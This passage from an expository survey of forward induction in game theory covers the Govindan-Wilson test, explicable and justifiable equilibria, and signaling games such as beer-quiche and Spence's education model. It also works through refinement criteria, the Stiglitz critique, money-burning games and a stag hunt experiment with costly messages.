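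The test also does not rank irrelevant strategies against one another. Both results therefore pass in the game with two equally bad strategies, X and Y, where the order of deletion decided whether player 1 ended up with 2 or 1. Man defends this equal treatment on the grounds that the reason for deleting X, that a rational player would not choose it, applies equally to Y, so deleting X alone amounts to deleting both and then putting Y back.

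Zheng is less satisfied with the lack of ranking because a player may still consider a dominated strategy more likely than the strategy that dominates it. The test also runs only once (Dilmé calls it a one-step procedure), and Dilmé and Man both propose versions that repeat the exclusion after each round of restricted beliefs.

### A game with one sensible deviation

In the outside option game, it hardly matters whether player 2 thinks that player 1 knows the outcome, because B is a poor choice either way. Man uses a game from Reny in which that assumption decides the result. Player 1 chooses Out, T or B in a single move. Player 2 moves only after T or B, without knowing which she chose.

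| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (6,−1) | (0,1) |
| B | (5,1) | (1,−1) |
| Out | (2,2) | (2,2) |

Player 2's best reply is L to B and R to T. If he plays L with probability q, player 1 earns 6q from T and 1 + 4q from B. Staying out earns her 2, and B earns more than that when q is above 1/4. She therefore stays out only if q is at most 1/4, and T then earns her at most 1.5.

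B is therefore relevant for the outcome Out, because it is optimal when q is exactly 1/4, and T is irrelevant. Player 2's information set is relevant because B reaches it. He must be certain that player 1 chose B, so he plays L. Player 1 would then earn 5 from B or 6 from T, more than the 2 she gets by staying out, so Out fails the test.

In the only other equilibrium, player 1 mixes T and B with probability 1/2 each, and player 2 does the same with L and R. Player 1's expected payoff is then 3 from either T or B, and player 2's is 0 from either L or R. All four strategies are relevant for this outcome, and play reaches player 2's information set, so the outcome passes. Player 2 does worse than under Out, which would give him 2.

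The belief that eliminates Out differs from player 2's belief in the equilibrium that survives. Under the first belief, player 2 rejects T as an explanation for the deviation and answers with L, but a player 1 who expected L would choose T, because T gives her a higher payoff against L. In the surviving equilibrium she chooses T half the time. The test proves by contradiction that the players cannot all expect Out and also interpret deviations in the required way. It does not predict how a player who did expect Out would end up playing.

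### Explanations from equilibria with other outcomes

Reny proposed both weakly sequential equilibrium and explicable equilibrium in a 1992 paper. Explicable equilibrium belongs to a family of restrictions on beliefs. The weakest restriction follows from assuming that deviators maximize expected utility, and the strongest gives the backward induction outcome in generic games where players see every earlier move.

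In Man's account, a strategy has an explanation if it is a best reply to some mixture of the behavior in weakly sequential equilibria, whatever their outcomes. Strategies without an explanation must be infinitely less likely than strategies with one. The procedure then repeats with the equilibria that remain.

In Reny's game, T and B both have explanations, because player 1 uses both in the mixed equilibrium. If player 1 does not stay out, player 2 may therefore think she believed they were playing that equilibrium. He can then give T a probability of at least 1/2 and answer with R, so player 1 stays out. Out is thus explicable, but it fails the forward induction test, because Govindan and Wilson's deviator knows that the outcome was to be Out and so cannot believe they were playing the mixed equilibrium. The choice between the two concepts depends on whether a deviator can be assumed to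 know the outcome.

Neither concept is stricter than the other in every game. Man uses the following simultaneous-move game to compare versions of both that also require best replies against small trembles.

| Player 1's strategy | L | C | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | (3,3) | (2,3) | (1,0) |
| B | (0,1) | (0,2) | (4,4) |
| M | (0,2) | (0,1) | (0,0) |

In the equilibrium (T,L), player 2 earns 3 from either L or C against T, so his choice between them depends on which other strategy he thinks player 1 is more likely to play by mistake. L does better against M, and C does better against B. Both M and B earn player 1 nothing against L, and both are irrelevant for this outcome. Under the forward induction test, player 2 may consider M at least as likely as B, so (T,L) passes.

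Explicable equilibrium excludes (T,L). B has an explanation because (B,R) is another equilibrium, but M has none because it earns less than T whatever player 2 does. Player 2 must then consider B far more likely than M, which makes C better than L. Man replies that a player who knows the outcome is (3,3) has no more reason to choose B than M. She also acknowledges the opposing intuition that ruling out M requires only a weak notion of rationality, while ruling out B requires player 2 to trust that player 1 shares his expectation.

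### Whole plans and single moves

McLennan (1985), in *Justifiable Beliefs in Sequential Equilibrium*, proposed a procedure that examines one action at a time. As Dilmé describes it, an action is useless if it is not a best reply in any sequential equilibrium of the game, whatever the outcome. A player at an information set must give probability zero to a path that contains more useless actions than another path to the same set. Actions that are not best replies in any remaining equilibrium become useless at the second order, and the process repeats until no new useless actions appear. The surviving sequential equilibria are called justifiable.

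McLennan's opening example resembles the outside option game, except that player 1 makes all her choices at once. She can take (2,0), or choose one of two moves that player 2 cannot tell apart. One leads to (1,1) or (0,0), and the other to (0,0) or (3,3). The first of these moves gives her at most 1, less than the sure 2, so it is useless. Player 2 must then expect the other move, and his best reply to it leads to (3,3), so player 1 gives up the sure 2. The procedure therefore reaches the result that forward induction suggests.

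It does not reach that result in the original outside option game, where player 1 first chooses between Out and In and then between T and B. In is a best reply in the equilibrium that leads to T and L. B is a best reply in the equilibrium where player 1 stays out and player 2 would play R, because B is player 1's best choice against R once she is in the subgame. No action is useless, so player 2's belief is unrestricted and Out is justifiable. But different equilibria justify In and B, and a player 1 who expected R would not have gone in to play B. Govindan and Wilson assess In followed by B as one plan and exclude it because it earns at most 1.

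The table shows whether Out survives in each game, with the outside option game in both forms.

| Game | Forward induction test | Explicable equilibrium | Justifiable equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside option game, two moves for player 1 | fails | fails | survives |
| Outside option game, one move for player 1 | fails | fails | fails |
| Reny's game | fails | survives | survives |

Dilmé changes McLennan's procedure so that it considers only sequential equilibria with the proposed outcome. In Reny's game, this change excludes Out, because T is useless under that outcome. In the two-move outside option game, Out still survives. In is useless there because player 1 does worse by going in than by staying out in both sequential equilibria with that outcome. But In lies on both the path to T and the path to B, so the two paths contain the same number of useless actions, and player 2 can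 still believe that player 1 chose B.

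## Signaling games: beer and quiche, and education as a signal

Economists often apply forward induction to signaling games, in which one player, the sender, has private information and another, the receiver, tries to infer it from her behavior. The sender's private information is called her type t, such as how strong or how productive she is. Nature first draws t from a finite list, using probabilities that both players know. The sender learns her type and chooses a message m, which can be any visible action. The receiver sees the message but not the type, and chooses an action a. The sender's payoff u₁(t,m,a) and the receiver's payoff u₂(t,m,a) can depend on all three.

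These games usually have many equilibria, because Bayes' rule does not determine what the receiver should believe after a message that no type sends. If he thinks badly enough of anyone who sends it, no type will. Restricting those beliefs can narrow the set of equilibrium outcomes only when messages affect payoffs. Zeng (2025) notes in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games* that when they don't, every equilibrium outcome can arise from an equilibrium in which the sender uses every message, so there are no beliefs after unused messages to restrict.

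In a signaling game, each player moves at most once along any path, so sequential and weakly sequential equilibrium coincide. A pure strategy for the sender assigns a message to each type. The strategy is relevant for an outcome if, in some equilibrium with that outcome, the message it assigns to each type is optimal for that type.

To find the relevant strategies, we only need to take one unused message and one type at a time, and check whether some equilibrium with the proposed outcome leaves that type indifferent between the unused message and the message she sends in that outcome. This is enough because the messages that the types send in the proposed outcome are always optimal for them. So if a relevant strategy has several types sending an unused message, the strategy in which only one of them sends it is also relevant.

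Du's lecture slides *Signaling Games and Forward Induction* (2023) turn the test into roughly the following procedure. The first step is to find the replies to the unused message that give no type a reason to send it but leave at least one type exactly indifferent. The receiver is then assumed to be certain that the message came from one of the types that some such reply leaves indifferent. The outcome survives if and only if he can still deter every type with a best reply.

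### Beer and quiche

Cho and Kreps's *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria* (1987) introduced the best-known example. The sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1, and she chooses beer or quiche for breakfast. The receiver sees her breakfast and decides whether to fight her. A strong sender gets 1 from beer, a weak sender gets 1 from quiche, and each gets 0 from the other breakfast. Either type gets another 2 if the receiver doesn't fight. The receiver gets 1 if he fights a weak sender or leaves a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The table lists the sender's payoff first.

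| Sender's type and breakfast | Receiver fights | Receiver does not fight |
|---|---|---|
| Strong, beer | (1,0) | (3,1) |
| Strong, quiche | (0,0) | (2,1) |
| Weak, beer | (0,1) | (2,0) |
| Weak, quiche | (1,1) | (3,0) |

The receiver wants to fight if he thinks the sender is more likely weak than strong. In both of the game's equilibrium outcomes, the two types eat the same breakfast. The receiver then learns nothing from it and does not fight, because nine senders in ten are strong.

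Suppose both types eat quiche. A strong sender gets 2 and a weak one gets 3. If the receiver fights beer drinkers with probability f, beer would give the strong type 3 − 2f, so f must be at least 1/2 to keep that type from switching. The receiver is willing to fight if he thinks a beer drinker is weak with probability at least 1/2.

That belief can come from a sequential equilibrium. Dilmé (2024), in *Sequentially Stable Outcomes*, supports the outcome with trembles in which the weak type deviates by mistake much more often than the strong type. For example, if the weak type drinks beer by mistake once in 100 breakfasts and the strong type once in 10,000, a beer drinker is weak with about 92 percent probability, even though weak senders are rare.

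The weak type gets 3 from quiche and at most 2 from beer, so no relevant strategy has her drinking beer. When f is 1/2, the strong type gets 2 from either breakfast, so the strategy "strong drinks beer, weak eats quiche" is relevant. The receiver must therefore be certain that a beer drinker is strong, and he leaves her alone. The strong type then gets 3 from beer and switches to it, so the outcome fails the test.

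The other outcome, in which both types drink beer, passes the test. The strong type gets 3, her highest possible payoff, and could get at most 2 from quiche. The weak type gets 2, and would get 3 − 2f from quiche if the receiver fought quiche eaters with probability f. At f = 1/2 she is indifferent, so "strong drinks beer, weak eats quiche" is again relevant. The receiver must therefore be certain that anyone eating quiche is weak. He would then fight, and the weak type would get only 1 from quiche, so she stays with beer.

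### Four criteria for unused messages

Cho and Kreps reached the same conclusion about the quiche outcome with the Intuitive Criterion, and Banks and Sobel's work from the same year led to related rules. Each rule starts from a sequential equilibrium outcome and takes a message m that no type sends in it. Let u*(t) be type t's payoff in the outcome. Among the replies to m, pure or mixed, that are best for the receiver under some belief about the sender's type, let D(t) be the set that would give type t more than u*(t), and D⁰(t) the set that would give her exactly u*(t).

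| Criterion | The receiver rules out type t after m if | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Intuitive Criterion | every reply would leave t worse off than her usual message does | D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) is empty |
| D1 | one other type gains from every reply at which t gains or breaks even | D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊆ D(t′) for some t′ ≠ t |
| D2 | at every reply where t gains or breaks even, some other type gains, possibly a different one each time | D(t) ∪ D⁰(t) ⊆ ⋃ D(t′) over all t′ ≠ t |
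| Never a Weak Best Response | at every reply where t breaks even, some other type gains | D⁰(t) ⊆ ⋃ D(t′) over all t′ ≠ t |

Each condition in the table implies the one below it, so the receiver rules out more types as we go down. Man cites an example from Cho and Kreps in which Never a Weak Best Response excludes strictly more than D1 and D2 do.

The Intuitive Criterion has a further step that decides whether the outcome fails. Let T(m) be the types that the receiver rules out after m. The outcome fails if some type t′ would gain from m whatever the receiver did, as long as his reply was a best reply to a belief about the remaining types:

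u*(t′) < min u₁(t′,m,a), over all actions a that are best replies to some belief that excludes T(m).

In the beer–quiche game, the weak type gets 3 when both types eat quiche and would get at most 2 from beer. The receiver therefore concludes that anyone who drinks beer is strong, and his only best reply is not to fight. The strong type then gains by switching to beer, so the outcome in which both types eat quiche fails forward induction.

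The Intuitive Criterion's reasoning differs slightly from that of the forward induction test. Under the Intuitive Criterion, the strong type might hope for a payoff of 3 from drinking beer. Under the forward induction test, she expects the outcome in which both types eat quiche, so the best she can hope for from beer is 2. In this game, the strong type has a possible reason to drink beer under either approach, but the weak type does not.

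### Why the test excludes everything the criteria exclude

Man proved that the forward induction test is at least as demanding as each of the four criteria. In a signaling game with generic payoffs, an outcome that fails the Intuitive Criterion also fails the test. If D1, D2 or Never a Weak Best Response rules out type t after message m, every pure strategy in which t sends m is irrelevant.

The claim about irrelevant strategies has the shorter proof. Suppose one of the three criteria rules out type t for the unused message m, but t sends m in some relevant strategy. Then t is indifferent between m and her usual message in some equilibrium with the given outcome, so the receiver's reply to m in that equilibrium belongs to D⁰(t). Because the criterion rules out t, another type would gain by sending m and receiving that reply, which contradicts equilibrium. So no relevant strategy has t sending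 m.

Suppose an outcome fails the Intuitive Criterion because of message m. The types in T(m) always do worse with m than with their equilibrium messages, so no relevant strategy has them sending it. The test restricts the receiver's beliefs after m only if some relevant strategy sends m, so we must also show that one does. Since the outcome comes from an equilibrium, some belief leads the receiver to a reply that deters every type, and since it fails the criterion, some other belief leads him to a reply that tempts type t′. The receiver's best replies change without gaps as his belief changes, so some belief between these two has a best reply that leaves at least one type exactly indifferent and gives no type a reason to deviate. The strategy in which only that indifferent type sends m is therefore relevant.

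The receiver must therefore confine his belief to types outside T(m). The outcome failed the criterion because t′ gains from m under every best reply to such a belief, so no equilibrium with that outcome can satisfy the test.

Man assumes generic payoffs so that she can use the original definition without the problem of weakly dominated strategies. The argument relies mainly on there being a single receiver who replies once to the message.

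### When the converse holds

With a single sender, the converse holds for Never a Weak Best Response. If the criterion does not rule out t after m, then there is a reply to m at which t breaks even and no other type gains. In any equilibrium with the given outcome, we can replace the receiver's reply to m with this one, along with the belief that justifies it. No type sends m, so the outcome is the same, and the result is still an equilibrium. Because t is now indifferent, the strategy in which only t sends m is relevant. One round of Never a Weak Best Response therefore leaves exactly the types that the receiver may consider under the forward induction test.

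The other criteria can be weaker than the test. The Intuitive Criterion may keep types that the test excludes. It also rejects an outcome only if the same type gains from deviating under every remaining reply, whereas an outcome fails the test if at least one type gains under each remaining reply, even if that type differs between replies.

In many economic applications the differences shrink because all types agree about which replies are better. Every worker prefers a higher wage, for example, and both types in the beer-quiche game prefer not to fight. Cho and Sobel (1990) showed that D1 is then equivalent to forward induction. Suppose some reply gives type t exactly its equilibrium payoff and gives t′ more than its own. Any reply that t prefers to this one, t′ also prefers, so t′ gains there too. A single other type is then enough to exclude t, which is the D1 condition. In finite games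 of this kind, D1 also picks out the stable outcomes, which have an equilibrium nearby after every small perturbation of the players' strategies. Dilmé has shown that sequentially stable outcomes, a newer concept, pass the Intuitive Criterion, D1 and D2 in all signaling games.

Forward induction can be much weaker when several senders share the same information. *Simple forward induction in monotonic multi-sender signaling games* (Vida, Honryo and Āzacis, 2026) gives an example with two established firms that know whether costs in their industry are low or high. A possible entrant sees their prices and competes harder if it thinks costs are low. If everyone knew the costs, both firms would charge 2 when costs are low and 3 when they are high. But in one equilibrium, the firms charge 2.8 and 2.9 when costs are high. The firm charging 2.8 would earn more at 2.95, except that the entrant would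 then conclude that costs are low and that both firms had left their usual price of 2, and would compete as hard as possible.

This strange outcome passes the forward induction test. For each low-cost firm, some equilibrium with the same outcome exists in which changing its price would not lower its profit. Both changes are therefore relevant, and the entrant may believe that both happened at once. Vida and colleagues also require the receiver to attribute a surprise to a single deviator when possible. The entrant then still infers high costs from the other firm's price of 2.9, so the firm charging 2.8 can safely raise its price, and the outcome fails this stronger test. Repeated rounds of forward induction would also eliminate it.

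### Education as a signal

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) introduced a model in which education is the message. In the simple version that Zeng uses, a worker's productivity is either 1 or 2, and education does not change it. A level e of education costs the worker e divided by her productivity, so the more productive type pays half as much for it. Firms compete to hire her, which drives the wage up to her expected productivity given her education. Her payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

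Suppose that nine tenths of workers have high productivity, and that education comes in steps of 0.05, which keeps the number of messages finite. In one equilibrium no worker gets any education, and both types earn a wage of 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 1 = 1.9. Firms believe that anyone with some education has low productivity, which supports this equilibrium because education would lower the wage to 1.

Suppose a worker unexpectedly gets 0.15 units of education. Firms never pay more than 2, so a low-productivity worker could get at most 2 − 0.15 = 1.85, which is less than 1.9. A high-productivity worker's cost is 0.075, so she could get as much as 1.925. If firms offered 1.975 after seeing 0.15, she would get exactly 1.9 and be indifferent. The strategy "high productivity gets 0.15, low productivity gets none" is therefore relevant, while no relevant strategy has the low type getting 0.15. The test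 then requires firms that see 0.15 to be certain that the worker has high productivity, so they pay 2. The high type gains 0.025 by getting the education, so the outcome in which nobody gets any fails the test.

The surviving outcome separates the two types. Low-productivity workers get no education and earn 1. High-productivity workers choose an education level of 1 and earn 2, for a payoff of 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. A low-productivity worker who copied them would get a payoff of 2 − 1 = 1, so she has nothing to gain.

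This outcome passes the test. At an unused level such as 0.5, the low type would gain at any wage above 1.5, but the high type only at wages above 1.75. Any wage that left the high type indifferent would make the low type strictly better off, so only the low type sends 0.5 in a relevant strategy. Firms that see 0.5 therefore pay 1, and at that wage neither type gains by choosing it. The same reasoning covers every level between 0 and 1, and neither type would gain from a level above 1 at any wage up to 2.

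Outcomes with even more education fail. High-productivity workers who chose 1.5 would get 1.25. A low-productivity worker could get at most 0.95 from a level of 1.05, so firms would have to attribute that level to the high type, who would get 1.475 from it. Man reports that in suitably discretized versions of the model, forward induction selects the separating outcome with the least education, known as the Riley outcome.

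The outcome without education fails the Govindan–Wilson test only if education comes in steps small enough that some level lies strictly between 0 and 0.2, where a high-productivity worker would gain from a wage of 2. The Intuitive Criterion rejects the outcome only if some level lies strictly between 0.1 and 0.2. At 0.05, a low-productivity worker would also gain from a wage of 2, so the criterion does not rule her out. The test does, because any wage that left her indifferent would make a high-productivity worker better off than she is without education. If education came in steps of 0.25, the smallest level would cost a high-productivity worker 0.125 and leave her with at most 1.875. Neither type could gain by deviating, so the outcome would pass.

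With three productivity levels, the Intuitive Criterion and D1 can give different results. Zeng considers workers with productivities 1, 2 and 3, in proportions of 0.35, 0.20 and 0.45. In one equilibrium the low and medium types get no education and earn about 1.36, while the high type chooses a level of 3.27 and has a payoff of 1.91. A low type who deviates to a level of 1 gains if the wage is above 2.36, a medium type if it is above 1.86, and a high type if it is above 2.24. All three thresholds are below 3, the highest wage firms could offer, so the Intuitive Criterion rules out no type, and firms may hold the pessimistic belief that supports the equilibrium. Under D1 they must attribute the deviation to the medium type, who gains at every wage that would leave either of the others at least as well off. They then pay 2, the medium type gets 1.5 instead of 1.36, and the equilibrium fails.

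### The Stiglitz critique

In the example with two types, the test rejects an outcome in which every worker gets 1.9 and keeps one in which low-productivity workers get 1 and high-productivity workers get 1.5. If education came in fine enough steps, the conclusion would be the same even if only one worker in a million had low productivity. Both types would then get almost 2 in the outcome without education, while high-productivity workers would still get 1.5 in the separating outcome, because the education they need depends on how much a low-productivity worker would gain by imitating them, not on how many such workers there are. If there were no low-productivity workers, the payoff of high-productivity workers would jump to 2.

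Joseph Stiglitz objected to the reasoning behind this result, and Cho and Kreps discussed the objection in their original paper. If firms conclude that anyone with 0.15 units of education has high productivity, they should also conclude that workers without education have low productivity, because the high-productivity workers have all chosen education. Firms would then pay uneducated workers 1. A low-productivity worker would now prefer to get 0.15 units as well, since 2 − 0.15 = 1.85 is more than 1. But if both types do this, education reveals nothing and the wage is 1.9 again. The high type ends up with 1.825, less than the 1.9 she started with, so she had no good reason to deviate.

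According to Zeng, the problem with the Intuitive Criterion is that it changes firms' beliefs about an unexpected message but not their beliefs about the expected one. The forward induction test has the same feature, because its deviator knows the outcome, including the wage of uneducated workers.

A defender of the test can reply that it is only an argument by contradiction, as in Reny's game, and does not predict where play will end up. As long as everyone expects an outcome without education, uneducated workers earn 1.9 and a low-productivity worker has no reason to copy the deviation. The chain of adjustments in Stiglitz's argument starts only after people stop expecting that outcome. Another defense appeals to stability, which selects the separating outcome on different grounds, but a critic may well take the example as a reason to doubt stability too.

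The defense by contradiction is more convincing if the deviation is a rare surprise from one worker. If firms think every high-productivity worker would reason the same way, they should expect few such workers among the uneducated, which weakens the defense. Forward induction relies on reasons that any player in the same position would share, so the critique is strong here.

The same check does not change the conclusion about beer–quiche. If strong senders switch from quiche to beer, the receiver will infer that quiche eaters are weak and fight them. Weak senders then get 1 from quiche and would get 2 by switching to beer as well. Once everyone drinks beer, the sender is still strong with probability 0.9, so the receiver does not fight. The strong type then gets 3, more than the 2 she got from quiche, so she gains from deviating even after everyone has adjusted.

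### Undefeated equilibrium

In 1993 George Mailath, Masahiro Okuno-Fujiwara and Andrew Postlewaite proposed a criterion that avoids Stiglitz's objection by comparing whole equilibria. It considers an equilibrium in which no type sends message m and a rival equilibrium in which some group of types does. If every type in the group does at least as well in the rival, and at least one does better, the receiver should interpret m as coming from that group. The rival defeats the original equilibrium if the original relies on a belief that conflicts with this interpretation. An equilibrium is undefeated if no rival defeats it.

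When nine tenths of workers have high productivity, this criterion rejects the separating outcome. In another equilibrium, both types choose an education level of 0.05 and earn a wage of 1.9, for payoffs of 1.85 to low-productivity workers and 1.875 to high-productivity workers. Both types do better than in the separating equilibrium, where nobody chooses 0.05 and firms believe that only a low-productivity worker would. The outcome in which nobody gets education defeats that equilibrium because it saves everyone the cost, and is itself undefeated.

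The result depends on the proportions of the types, as Stiglitz's critique suggests it should. If more than half of workers had low productivity, the wage without education would be below 1.5. High-productivity workers would then prefer the separating equilibrium, which would defeat the one without education.

In beer–quiche, however, both pooling equilibria are undefeated. The strong type does better when both types drink beer, but the weak type gets only 2 in that equilibrium and 3 in the quiche equilibrium, so the beer equilibrium does not defeat the quiche equilibrium. The criterion avoids a doubtful conclusion about education, but it no longer rules out the quiche equilibrium, and ruling out that equilibrium is what made forward induction attractive.

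### Persuasive selection

Zeng proposed a way to get both results. He again compares a current equilibrium with a challenger, and looks at the types that send some message in the challenger. At least one of them must strictly prefer the challenger. Others may prefer the current equilibrium, but they may lose its benefits once the types that prefer the challenger have switched. If each of these remaining types in turn would do at least as well by switching too, the challenger is "more persuasive" than the current equilibrium.

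In beer–quiche, the strong type prefers the beer equilibrium. If she leaves the quiche equilibrium for it, quiche reveals weakness and leads to a fight, so the weak type gets 1 by staying and 2 by following. The beer equilibrium is therefore more persuasive than the quiche equilibrium. The reverse is not true, because if weak senders left the beer equilibrium for quiche, beer would reveal strength and strong senders would keep drinking it and get 3. In the education example, both types prefer the equilibrium without education, so it is more persuasive than the separating one, and neither type switches only because the other has.

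The three-productivity example involves both steps. If nobody gets education, everyone receives 2.1. In another equilibrium, the medium and high types both choose an education level of about 1.69 and receive payoffs of 1.85 and 2.13, while the low type gets 1. The high type slightly prefers this equilibrium. Once she chooses education, the wage for uneducated workers falls from 2.1 to 1.36, so the medium type chooses it too. (Zeng prints the education level as 1.1, but the low type would then copy the others, and the payoffs he reports require 1.69.)

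| Game | Forward induction test | Undefeated | Most persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer–quiche | both drink beer | both drink beer; both eat quiche | both drink beer |
| Two productivities, nine tenths high | types separate | no education | no education |
| Three productivities | types separate | no education; medium and high types at 1.69 | medium and high types at 1.69 |

Zeng proves that in a broad class of games like Spence's, the most persuasive equilibrium is the one that gives the highest type her largest equilibrium payoff, with any ties broken by the payoff of the next type down. The outcome is unique for almost all proportions of types. With productivities of 1 and 2, the most persuasive outcome switches from separation to no education when low-productivity workers make up half of the population or less. Zeng also points to some support from a 1997 model by Georg Nöldeke and Larry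 Samuelson, in which players gradually adjust their behavior. In the two-type version, the most persuasive outcome is always among those that play keeps returning to, but the Riley outcome may not be.

Persuasive selection can also produce cycles. In one of Zeng's examples, there are two equally likely types, and each has an equilibrium that gives her a payoff of 1 and the other type 0.1. Each equilibrium is more persuasive than the other, because the type who does well in it wants the receiver to interpret the same message in her favor. Zeng suggests that players might then settle for a third equilibrium that gives both types 0.1 and does not depend on how the receiver interprets that message, but he does not offer this as a general rule. He also leaves open how to extend persuasive selection to games with several stages and more players, which the forward induction test already covers.

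## Coordination after a costly move: theory, experiments and economic uses

In the outside option game, player 2 can use a surprising move to infer what player 1 will do next, rather than what she already knows, as in a signaling game. Theorists have studied this kind of inference mostly in games where a player can give something up before a coordination problem, and experimenters have used the same games to test whether people reason this way.

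### The option to burn money

Suppose that player 1 can "burn money" before the two players play the battle of the sexes. Burning lowers her payoff by one unit whatever happens in the game and does not affect player 2's payoff. Before the game starts, player 2 sees whether she has burned money.

| Player 1's choice | No burning, L | No burning, R | Burning, L | Burning, R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T | (3,1) | (0,0) | (2,1) | (−1,0) |
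| B | (0,0) | (1,3) | (−1,0) | (0,3) |

Van Damme proposed games of this form, as did Ben-Porath and Dekel (1992), independently, in *Signaling Future Actions and the Potential for Sacrifice*. The waste does not change either player's incentives in the play that follows.

The game has four Nash equilibrium outcomes. In three of them, player 1 keeps her money and the players reach (T,L), (B,R) or the randomized equilibrium, which give her 3, 1 and 3/4 respectively. In the fourth, she burns money and the players reach (T,L), for a net payoff of 2. She would never burn money to reach (B,R) or the randomized equilibrium, because she would get 0 or −1/4, and she can guarantee herself 3/4 by keeping her money and playing T with probability 1/4.

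Suppose the players expect no burning followed by (B,R), which gives player 1 a payoff of 1. Let q be the probability that player 2 would answer burning with L. If player 1 burns, she earns 3q − 1 by playing T and −q by playing B, so she does not gain by burning as long as q is at most 2/3. At q = 2/3, burning and then playing T also earns 1, so that strategy is relevant. Burning and then playing B never earns more than 0, so it is irrelevant. If player 2 sees burning, he must therefore be certain of T, and he answers with L. Player 1 would then get 2 by burning, so this outcome fails the Govindan–Wilson test. The randomized equilibrium without burning, which gives her 3/4, fails in the same way, because burning and then playing T earns 3/4 at q = 7/12, while burning and then playing B still earns at most 0.

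Suppose the players expect player 1 to burn and then reach (T,L), which gives her 2. Keeping her money and playing T would also earn her 2 if player 2 answered with L two-thirds of the time, so this strategy is relevant. Keeping it and playing B earns at most 1, so it is not relevant. If she doesn't burn, player 2 must therefore again be certain of T and play L. Player 1 then gets 3 by not burning, so this outcome fails too.

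That leaves the outcome in which player 1 doesn't burn and the players choose (T,L), her favorite match, which gives her a payoff of 3. Burning could earn her at most 2, so no relevant strategy involves burning, and the outcome passes the test however player 2 would respond to burning.

All three failures repeat the argument against staying out. The equivalent sure payoff is 1.75 in the randomized case and 2 in the others.

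### One application or five rounds

Ben-Porath and Dekel reached this conclusion by repeatedly deleting weakly dominated strategies. In the game above, that takes five rounds:

1. Delete burning followed by B, because player 1 can always secure 3/4 without burning.
2. Delete player 2's strategies that answer burning with R, because only T now follows burning.
3. Delete no burning followed by B, which earns at most 1, because burning followed by T now earns 2 for certain.
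4. Delete player 2's strategy that answers no burning with R.
5. Delete burning, because no burning followed by T now earns 3.

In the third round, player 2 reasons that player 1 could have had 2 by burning, so if she did not burn, she must be hoping for more than 2. This depends on her knowing how he would have responded to burning, which in turn depends on his knowing that she would not play B after burning. The forward induction test replaces this chain with separate short arguments, each starting from an outcome that the players are supposed to expect. But if player 2 expected no particular outcome and saw player 1 keep her money, he would still need the long chain to conclude that she will play T.

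Ben-Porath and Dekel proved a general version. If player 1 has a single favorite outcome, player 2's part in it is his only best reply, and player 1 can burn any multiple of a small enough unit, then iterated deletion leaves only her favorite outcome, with nothing burned. The result also holds for stable outcomes.

Allowing player 1 to burn only a single fixed amount may not be enough, however. In one of their examples, both players prefer a match worth 90 each to a match worth 72 each, and mismatches pay nothing. Player 1 can secure 40 without burning, so deletion removes "burn, then play for 72" only if the amount is at least 32. But burning 32 leaves her with at most 58, which is less than 72, so deletion cannot remove "don't burn, then play for 72". The process stops there, and both matches survive.

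The forward induction test has a different difficulty with the same game, in that no single burned amount rejects both the match worth 72 and the randomized equilibrium, which is worth 40. The test rejects the match worth 72 if player 1 can burn any amount below 18. For example, if she burns 10, she must be hoping for the better match, which would still leave her with 80, since the worse one would leave her with 62. But the randomized equilibrium passes at such small amounts, because a player who expects only 40 might burn 10 in the hope of either match, so player 2 learns little. The test rejects the randomized equilibrium only if the amount is above 32.

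### When both players can burn

When one player can waste money, the other usually can too. Ben-Porath and Dekel considered a game in which both players get 9 if they cooperate and 6 if neither does, while a player who cooperates alone gets 0 and the other gets 7. Before playing, the players simultaneously choose whether to burn 1.5. The only strategy that iterated deletion removes for each player is to burn and then refuse to cooperate whatever the other did.

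Even the outcome in which both players burn and then both refuse to cooperate survives iterated deletion. It gives each player 4.5 and is not a Nash equilibrium, because either could guarantee at least 6 by keeping the money and not cooperating. It survives because each player might burn in the belief that the other will not burn and will then cooperate. Iterated deletion does not start from an outcome that the players expect, so their beliefs need not agree.

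If the players can burn money one after the other before a battle of the sexes, the last mover has the advantage, since their signal can override the first. Ben-Porath and Dekel show that the last mover can also have the advantage when the other player has an outside option. In their example, the payoffs from coordinating are (5,1) and (1,5), and player 1 can take 2 instead of playing. If player 2 can burn 2 after player 1 enters, then under iterated deletion player 1 stays out.

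The Govindan–Wilson test gives the same result. Suppose the players expect player 1 to go in and reach (5,1). Player 2 gets only 1 there, so he would burn 2 only if he hoped for the match that would leave him with 3. If he burned, player 1 would have to believe this and give way, so the outcome fails the test. Staying out passes because player 2 may believe that player 1 would insist on her favorite match if he kept his money but give way if he burned it. He would then burn it, and going in would earn her only 1.

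Ben-Porath and Dekel concluded that players can signal their types more reliably than their future actions. A worker's education still reveals her productivity if the employer can also waste money, but when a player signals what she will do, the other player can signal back.

### Costly messages before a stag hunt

Iterated deletion is weak when both players can burn money, so experimenters can use such games to compare versions of forward induction. *Pre-Play Communication with Forgone Costly Messages* (Blume, Kriss and Weber, 2016) uses a stag hunt, where both players do best if both take a risky action, but either can play safe. Action 1 always pays 800. Action 2 pays 1,000 if the other player also chooses it and 0 otherwise, so it has the higher expected payoff only if the other player chooses it with a probability above 0.8.

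Before choosing an action, each player could send the message "1", the message "2" or nothing. Sending either message cost c. The players made this decision at the same time and saw each other's messages before they acted.

Suppose that c is between 0 and 200 and that the players expect to send no messages and play safe, earning 800 each. If Bob sends a message and then plays safe, he gets 800 − c, less than the 800 he expected. If he sends a message and then takes the risky action, he may get as much as 1,000 − c. Only the second strategy is relevant, so Ann must expect the risky action and match it. Bob then gains by sending the message, so the outcome fails the test.

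Outcomes in which one or both players pay for a message and both then take the risky action also fail. A player who sends nothing when a message was expected must be hoping for more than 1,000 − c, which the safe action cannot provide, so silence also signals the risky action. In the only pure-strategy equilibrium outcome that passes, both players send no message, take the risky action and earn 1,000 each.

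This prediction depends on the price. If a message costs more than 200, no one can gain by sending it, so it never appears in a relevant strategy and the safe outcome passes the test. If messages are free, a player who sends one and then plays safe still gets 800, so both actions are compatible with an unexpected message and the safe outcome again passes.

The restriction to pure strategies matters because, as Blume and colleagues note, some equilibria in which the players randomize over all three message choices also pass the test. Every combination of messages occurs in these equilibria, so the players never have an unexpected one to interpret.

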